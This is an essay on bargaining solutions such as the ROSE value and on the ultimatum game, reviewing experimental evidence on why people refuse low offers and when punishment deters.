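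When players know each other's payoffs, the CoCo value is the only solution that meets five conditions, one of which is that having more options never makes a player worse off. Diffractor argues for giving up this condition. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. Installing a steering wheel gives the driver another option, but the opponent can then ask the driver to swerve some of the time. We might pay somebody who can't avoid hurting us, but it doesn't follow that we should pay somebody who could choose not to.

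### Starting from a less hostile disagreement

Diffractor first suggests a disagreement point at which each player does what is best for themselves given what the other does. The players then split any further gains equally. In the vendors' example, this gives Ann 440 and Bob 240 even if Bob can call the inspector, because calling the inspector is never his best response.

But many games have several such points. In the minigame, both the fair equilibrium and the greedy one qualify. Under either one, the players already earn the largest possible total, so there is nothing further to split. The method therefore returns either 2 each or 3 and 1, depending on which equilibrium we start from.

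A commenter on the essay also doubts that hostile threats are as unrealistic as Diffractor thinks. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may sensibly include a fallback that would hurt it, because the fallback improves the deal it gets.

Ray and Vohra (2024) treat threats by groups differently, as limits on which agreements are possible. For example, suppose three people are dividing $12, and two of them could get $3 each by leaving the third out. An equal split already gives everyone $4, so the threat changes nothing. If the pair instead started with $3 each and all three split the remaining $6 equally, the pair would get $5 each and the third person $2.

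### The ROSE value

In 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. A coin toss decides which of two players has the initiative. That player commits to a move, assuming that the other will respond selfishly. The first player then gives the other just enough to choose the response with the largest combined payoff instead, and keeps the rest. If a different pair of moves would produce a larger combined payoff, the other player can propose it and keep the extra gain. Each player's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two results of the coin toss.

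In the vendors' example, suppose Ann has the initiative. She commits to the beach, where Bob would earn 100 by joining her. She pays him 20 to go to the airport instead, which leaves him with the same 100 and her with 580.

If Bob has the initiative, he commits to the beach. Ann would earn 300 by joining him, so he could pay her 60 to go to the airport and keep 140. But together they can earn 680 if they swap places, so Ann offers him the same 140 to swap and keeps 540. On average, Ann gets 560 and Bob gets 120.

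The inspector no longer helps Bob. If Ann has the initiative, Bob responds selfishly, so he doesn't call the inspector. If Bob has the initiative and commits to calling, there is nothing left to share. The same is true if the inspector would fine Ann $1,000.

Diffractor proves a more general version of this result. Suppose each player becomes able to destroy some of the other's payoff without lowering their own, whatever the other does. Their ROSE values stay the same. The players also earn the largest total they can, and each gets at least as much as they could guarantee alone.

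These guarantees assume that players can pay each other and know each other's payoffs. The method also assumes that each player is equally likely to have the initiative, and that a player without it won't retaliate. If the players can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, so they still have to bargain over which to choose.

The guarantee also doesn't cover threats that depend on what the other player does. Suppose Bob can commit to going to the beach and to calling the inspector only if Ann comes too. Her best response is now to go to the airport and earn 240, so when he has the initiative he can keep 200 instead of 140. His ROSE value rises from 120 to 150, but a bigger fine for Ann wouldn't raise it further, because her alternative is still worth 240.

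Refusing a low offer is a threat of the same kind, because the responder refuses only if the offer is low. Suppose we treat her whole policy as her move in the minigame. When the proposer has the initiative, he gets 3 and she gets 1. When she has it, she commits to refusing a greedy offer, and both get 2. The ROSE value is the average of these outcomes, 2.5 for him and 1.5 for her. With $10 to divide, whoever has the initiative can demand everything and get it. Both players are equally likely to have it, so each gets $5 on average.

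### What should the proposer do?

Suppose the responder has committed to refusing any offer below $5, and the proposer knows this. If he never gives in to threats, what he should offer depends on whether he considers her commitment a threat.

If the proposer uses Schelling's definition of a threat, he resists a responder who cares only about money and ends up with nothing instead of $5. He gives $5 to one who would rather refuse, however she came to have that preference. If he instead asks what she would have done without any influence, he also resists a responder who became vengeful to get better offers, but he has to find out why she is vengeful. By either definition, he should give $9 to someone who has always preferred nothing to a smaller share.

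If the proposer compares the responder's refusal with never having met her, no refusal is a threat, and he also gives in to a demand for $9.

If a threat is a demand for more than a fair share, a proposer who thinks an even split of $10 is fair offers $5 and resists a demand for $9, perhaps by conceding only some of the time. But if he thinks the responder is due $4, her demand for $5 looks like a threat to him. They might use custom to decide what is fair, but he would then resist a demand for half wherever responders customarily get less.

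Schelling adds that a threatened person should show obstinacy before the other side commits. For example, the proposer could make a final offer before the responder has bound herself. Once she has, resisting can benefit him only if it deters other responders who know that he resists.

For example, suppose a fraction *f* of responders demand $9 whatever the proposer does. The rest demand $9 if he gives in to such demands, but accept $5 if he doesn't. He gets $1 every time by giving in and averages 5(1 − *f*) dollars by resisting, so resisting is better if *f* is below 80%.

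By the same calculation, the proposer can sometimes do better by resisting a fair demand. Suppose a fraction *f* of responders always insist on $5, while the rest accept $1 if they know he won't offer more. He gets $5 by giving in and averages 9(1 − *f*) dollars by always offering $1, so resisting is better if *f* is below about 44%. A proposer who cares only about money therefore has no reason to give in to a demand just because it is fair. But if most responders believe they are due half and won't back down, he earns more by offering $5.

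## Do people refuse offers because they expected more?

Many people refuse low offers in experiments, but we can't tell why from the refusal alone. A responder may be frustrated because she expected more money. She may also dislike having less than the proposer, resent him for not making a fairer offer, or find it humiliating to accept. To separate these motives, researchers have varied what responders expect, what proposers can offer, and whom a refusal hurts.

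Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first ran the ultimatum game for money in 1982. The most common offer was an even split, and other researchers have repeated this result dozens of times, according to *Neural correlates of economic game playing*. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum, and responders refused 16% of offers.

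### Do people refuse more often than deterrence requires?

Yudkowsky compares his acceptance rule with human acceptance rates from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In that study, 306 psychology students in California each responded to twenty offers of a share of $10, four at each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5. Calvillo and Burgeno told them that the offers came from earlier participants and that a few students, chosen at random, would be paid according to their answers.

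| Offer | Accepted | Proposer's average | Refused | Least refusal that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 4% | – |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 21% | 20% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 55% | 31% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 73% | 40% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 80% | 47% |

Because a few students refused even $5, a proposer who makes that fair offer earns $4.80 on average. The last column shows how often responders must refuse a lower offer to keep the proposer from averaging more than $4.80 with it.

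The students refused $4 offers almost exactly as often as needed to deter proposers from making them, but they refused lower offers far more often than needed. For example, refusing 55% of $3 offers costs a responder an average of $1.65 per offer, while refusing just often enough to deter them would cost her 94 cents.

Yudkowsky suggests that responders may accept offers just often enough that the proposer gets, on average, about as much as he offered them. To do this exactly, a responder would accept an offer of $*q* with probability *q*/(10 − *q*). That gives 43% for $3 and 25% for $2, which are close to the students' actual rates, but the formula's 67% for $4 and 11% for $1 are too low. The formula also roughly fits the results for 403 Belgian students in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011). These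 students accepted 45% of €3 offers, 17% of €2 offers and 11% of €1 offers, so a proposer would average €3.15, €1.36 and €0.99 from those offers.

People may refuse low offers less often when they get only one offer. In another study by Calvillo and Burgeno, 184 students from the same university answered a single offer of $2, and 46% refused it. That is much less than the 73% among students who answered twenty offers, and only slightly more than deterrence requires. Perhaps the students who also saw offers of $4 and $5 came to expect more than $2. But Calvillo and Burgeno didn't assign students to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed in some other way.

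### Changing what responders expect

A better test is to change responders' expectations and then make them the same offer. In 2009, the psychologist Alan Sanfey did this by telling responders how much proposers had offered in earlier sessions. According to *Does unfairness sound wrong?*, responders refused unfair offers less often after learning that proposers tended to be unfair, and more often after learning that they tended to be fair. *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game* (Aina, Battigalli and Gamba, 2020) cites a 2004 experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser in which telling responders the average offer in their own session also affected which offers they refused.

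In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*, Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague (2013) changed responders' expectations through experience. One group first received thirty offers of around $12 out of $20, while another received thirty of around $4. Both groups then received thirty offers of around $8. The group used to high offers refused the $8 offers more often, according to *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, a later study with a similar design.

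This supports the frustration model over Rotemberg's theory of anger, in which repeated low offers don't make people more tolerant of selfishness.

Learning what proposers usually offer can change what a responder considers fair, as well as what they expect. Xiang and colleagues describe their method as training people in a norm. A responder who has seen thirty offers of $4 may come to think $8 is generous and accept it for that reason.

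*Neural correlates of economic game playing* describes an experiment that shows how hard it is to separate what responders expect from what they think the proposer deserves. When chance decided who would propose, half of the offers were even splits and the average offer was $4.37 out of $10. In another version, proposers earned their role in a contest, and the instructions called the players "seller" and "buyer". Fewer than a tenth of the offers were then even, and the average fell to $3.08. Yet responders refused only about 10% of offers in both versions. Responders in the second version may have expected less, or they may have thought the proposer deserved more.

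*Great expectations* (Chang and Sanfey, 2011) compared two models of how 18 people responded to offers. A model based on what responders expected predicted their choices better than one based on dislike of inequality, but the sample was very small.

Responders' decisions also seem to depend on how much they expect offers to vary. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* separates this from the average offer they expect. As Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte (2026) explain in *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, the expected average sets the threshold for an acceptable offer, but people who expect offers to vary widely apply that threshold less strictly and accept more low offers. The frustration formula can't account for this, because it uses only the average payoff a responder expected.

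### A direct test of the frustration model

Aina and colleagues tested the frustration model on 352 students in Milan, who each played one of two versions of the ultimatum minigame once. The proposer could choose a default split or make a greedy offer, which was the same in both versions. The default gave the proposer €8 in both versions, but gave the responder €8 in one and €11 in the other.

Some responders answered after seeing a greedy offer. Others said in advance whether they would accept one, without knowing what the proposer had done. Before playing, each responder guessed how many of the other proposers in the session would choose the default, and could earn money for a correct guess.

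The frustration model makes three predictions here:

- Among responders who see a greedy offer, those who were more confident of getting the default refuse more often.
- Responders refuse more often after seeing a greedy offer than in advance, because an offer can't frustrate someone who hasn't seen it.
- Raising the responder's default payoff from €8 to €11 leads to more refusals after a greedy offer, but makes no difference to answers given in advance.

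| Responder's default payoff | Refused after seeing the greedy offer | Refused in advance |
|---|---|---|
| €8 | 49% | 27% |
| €11 | 43% | 21% |

As the model predicted, responders who refused a greedy offer after seeing it had been more confident of the default. On average, they had put its chance at 62%, compared with 42% for those who accepted. But the gap was similar among responders who answered in advance (67% against 51%), where the model predicts none. Expectations seemed to matter more to responders who had seen the offer, but this difference could be due to chance.

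Responders also refused more often after seeing the offer, as predicted. EDT predicts the opposite for a responder who cares only about money and thinks the proposer can predict her, because her answer is no longer evidence about the offer once she has seen it.

Earlier experiments found different effects of timing. Aina and colleagues note that the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found more refusals when responders answered in advance. It covered experiments in which these responders named the lowest offer they would accept. Aina and colleagues suggest that people asked for a minimum may answer as if the proposer could see it, and so name a higher minimum than they would actually insist on.

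The prediction about the default payoff failed. Responders estimated the chance of the default at 54% on average in both versions. Other things equal, raising their default payoff by €3 should therefore have raised their expectation, and their frustration after a greedy offer, by about €1.62. Instead, they refused greedy offers slightly less often when the default payoff was higher. Only 72 responders received a greedy offer and then answered it, so the results don't rule out an increase in refusals of up to about 18 percentage points.

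This failure is more damaging than it may look, because the default payoff was the part of the responders' expectations that the experimenters controlled, and they only measured how likely each responder thought the default was. A responder who believes that any decent person would choose the default may both expect it and refuse anything less, even if disappointment has no effect on her.

Aina and colleagues suggest that moral outrage cancelled out the extra frustration. When the default gives both players €8, a greedy proposer has turned down an equal split, which may seem worse than turning down a split that favours the responder.

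In a 2018 experiment by Persson, which Aina and colleagues also discuss, people received unexpectedly low payoffs because of both chance and another player's choice. They reported negative emotions, but these emotions didn't affect how much they punished the other player.

The frustration model also fits poorly with the evidence on larger sums. It predicts that people are more likely to refuse a given share of a larger sum, so proposers who understood this would offer a larger share when more money was at stake. But *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), a meta-analysis, finds that the size of the sum has almost no effect on ultimatum offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues even find that proposers offer a smaller share of larger sums.

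### What else could the proposer have offered?

In 2003, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested a greedy offer of 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, changing only the proposer's alternative. When the proposer could have chosen 5 each, responders refused the greedy offer 44% of the time. When the only alternative was 2 for the proposer and 8 for the responder, they refused it 27% of the time, as Aina and colleagues report. *Reciprocity models revisited* compares twelve games and also finds that refusals of the same offer depend on the alternatives.

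A responder who cares only about final payoffs would treat the greedy offer the same way in both of Falk and colleagues' games. Perhaps people judge the proposer's intentions, and think he is less unkind to keep 8 if his only alternative was to give the 8 away.

Expectations could produce the same pattern. Proposers made the greedy offer 31% of the time when the alternative was an even split and 73% of the time when it was 2 for them and 8 for the responder. Responders who predicted this correctly and planned to accept would have expected about 4.07 in the first game and 3.62 in the second. The greedy offer would therefore have frustrated them less in the second game, and responders did refuse it less often there.

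The result doesn't fit LDT well as a description of how people behave. Yudkowsky thinks people behave somewhat like LDT agents, because they are more likely to accept $2 when the proposer couldn't have offered more. But suppose an LDT responder cares only about money and faces a proposer who can predict her. If his alternative is an even split, she can get 5 by refusing the greedy offer just over three eighths of the time. If his alternative gives her 8, she can get 8 by refusing just over three quarters of the time. She should therefore refuse more often in the second game, but people refused less often. Proposers who made the greedy offer in that game averaged 5.84, while the alternative would have given them only 2.

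An LDT responder might not try to get more than a fair share. But under Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, she would refuse the greedy offer about 38% of the time in both games, which doesn't match what people did either.

People also seem to care whether a person chose the offer. Aina and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Sally Blount, in which responders refused less often if an algorithm had divided the money at random between them and another person. A responder with simple anger, which is directed even at people who did nothing wrong, might still refuse. The result fits anger based on blame better, although people may also expect less from a random division.

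### When refusing doesn't hurt the proposer

In an impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps his share. The game can therefore be used to test whether people refuse in order to punish. In the frustration model, an angry responder accepts in this game because refusing wouldn't reduce the proposer's payoff. If she refuses because accepting would be humiliating, she should refuse about as often as in the ordinary game.

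Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in an impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. About as many refused in the impunity game when the proposer wouldn't find out. They see this as support for the idea that emotions act as a commitment. On this view, anger makes people ignore the immediate consequences, which helps them keep a reputation for refusing unfair treatment in the long run.

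Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found far fewer of these refusals. Each participant played 24 ultimatum games and 24 impunity games with changing partners. Proposers could offer 50% or an unfair 20%. Only the responders knew which game they were playing, so they had no reason to expect different offers in the two games. They refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game.

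In this experiment, most refusals disappeared when refusing couldn't hurt the proposer, whereas about half remained in the earlier one. Buskens and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments collected answers in advance, included only unfair offers, or included a fixed number of unfair offers. Responders may therefore have doubted that their answers affected a real proposer. Chowdhury and colleagues, who reviewed 31 studies, report that people generally refuse unfair offers less often in impunity games than in ultimatum games.

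Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse because of their preferences about what others receive, not because anger overrides their self-interest. Their evidence is that responders said unfair offers made them angrier in the impunity game, where they hardly ever refused. This is evidence against the idea that angry people ignore consequences, but it is consistent with the frustration model, in which a responder can be very angry and still accept because refusing would hurt only herself.

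Other measurements from the experiment are harder to explain by anger. Unfair offers made people frown, but those who frowned more weren't more likely to refuse. An electrical brain response that Buskens and colleagues interpret as a sign of violated expectations did help predict refusals. Prosocial responders, who give more weight to other people's payoffs, refused more often when an offer fell short of the fairness they expected. People may therefore refuse because they expected fair treatment, rather than because they are angry.

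*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (Yamagishi et al., 2012) casts doubt on the idea that people refuse unfair offers out of a general concern for fairness. People who refused unfair offers were no more cooperative or generous in other games, including the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, than people who accepted them. The refusers' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they refused because they didn't want to be put in an inferior position.

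This desire might also explain why people refuse offers in a private impunity game, where nobody else learns of the refusal. If so, a low offer may disappoint a responder because it implies that she has low status, and she can reject that status even if she can't punish the proposer.

### When does punishment deter people?

*Deterring Exploitation* (Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira, 2024, revised June 2026) tested when the prospect of punishment changes a proposer's behaviour. In the experiment, 328 students in Osaka each earned 1,000 yen by completing a task. The proposer in each pair could then take any fraction of the responder's money. The responder could retaliate by destroying her own money, which reduced the amount the proposer received.

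In some versions, the responder could instead destroy the proposer's original 1,000 yen at no cost to herself. In some, the proposer could give her money instead of taking it. The table counts money given as a negative amount taken.

| Version | Average share taken | Proposer's average earnings | Responder's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 54% | 1,449 yen | 458 yen |
| Proposer can also give | 61% | 1,388 yen | 375 yen |
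| Responder can punish for free | 59% | 951 yen | 406 yen |
| Both | 36% | 954 yen | 630 yen |

Responders punished much more when punishing was free, but proposers didn't take less unless they could also give. About forty pairs played each version. Taking fell from 54% in the basic game to 36% in the version with both options, but this drop was statistically significant in only one of two tests. The other comparisons with this version were clearer.

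When punishment was free and giving was impossible, proposers averaged 951 yen. They would have kept 1,000 yen if they had taken nothing and responders hadn't punished them. Punishment therefore made taking unprofitable on average, but it didn't deter proposers. Everyone played only once, so proposers couldn't learn from being punished.

Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that proposers expected less punishment when giving wasn't an option, because taking then seemed less wrong. If so, proposers were probably mistaken, since responders reduced their earnings by similar amounts for the same amount taken, whether or not they could have given. A responder may therefore need proposers to know both that she can punish them and what she will punish.

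This experiment also gives little support to the idea that anger drives punishment. Players rated emotions such as anger and irritation before and after the game, but changes in these ratings weren't significantly related to how responders behaved.

The effect of punishment by outsiders seems to depend on both its size and its probability. *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) combined 130 results from 40 papers with 10,289 participants. People treated others better when a third party could intervene, and the effect was larger when the intervention was stronger or more likely. The interventions included rewards and compensation as well as punishment, so the result doesn't show how much punishment alone would achieve.

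### Do these refusals show that people are irrational?

In most of these experiments, the players were anonymous and the proposer couldn't predict what a particular responder would do. Under all three decision theories, a responder who cared only about money should usually accept, because her own policy couldn't affect the offer. She might still benefit from other people's refusals. Given the acceptance rates in the Californian study, a proposer earns the most by offering $5, so even a responder who would secretly accept any offer would get $5.

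Yudkowsky concedes that people in experiments don't know each other's decision procedures, so one could criticise them for behaving like LDT agents who do know them. He suggests people may have a good sense of how others generally behave, or evolution may have given them an instinct for this kind of bargaining. The experiments don't distinguish this instinct from a habit people learned in repeated dealings.

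Some researchers have asked whether people refuse offers because they haven't thought carefully. Calvillo and Burgeno found that students who did better on questions with tempting wrong answers accepted slightly more offers. Other studies they cite found more refusals when people were drunk, short of sleep or under time pressure. But one found that disrupting a part of the brain involved in self-control made people accept more unfair offers, which suggests that refusing can take self-control too.

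Even if careful thinkers accept more often, accepting isn't necessarily the better policy. Yudkowsky reads off a graph that the students with the highest scores accepted about 92% of $4 offers and 99% of $5 offers. A proposer who knew he was facing one of them would average $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5. He would offer $4, so the student would average $3.68 instead of the $4.95 he would average from $5 offers.

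Whether refusing is rational also depends on what people want, and the experiments measure only money. Someone who would gladly pay $2 to stop a greedy proposer from getting $8 gets what she wants by refusing. In a private impunity game, however, refusing can't punish the proposer, and a policy of refusing wouldn't give him a reason to offer more. People who refuse there must want something other than money or punishment, such as self-respect, or be following a habit that doesn't help them in this game.

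An experiment could test whether people reason like LDT agents by varying whether the proposer saw an accurate prediction of the responder's answer before choosing his offer. The responder would know whether he had seen it when she was offered $2, and the two would never meet again. If she cared only about money, she would accept in both cases if she followed CDT or EDT, but if she followed LDT she would sometimes refuse when he had seen the prediction. A responder who refused out of anger could do so in either case.
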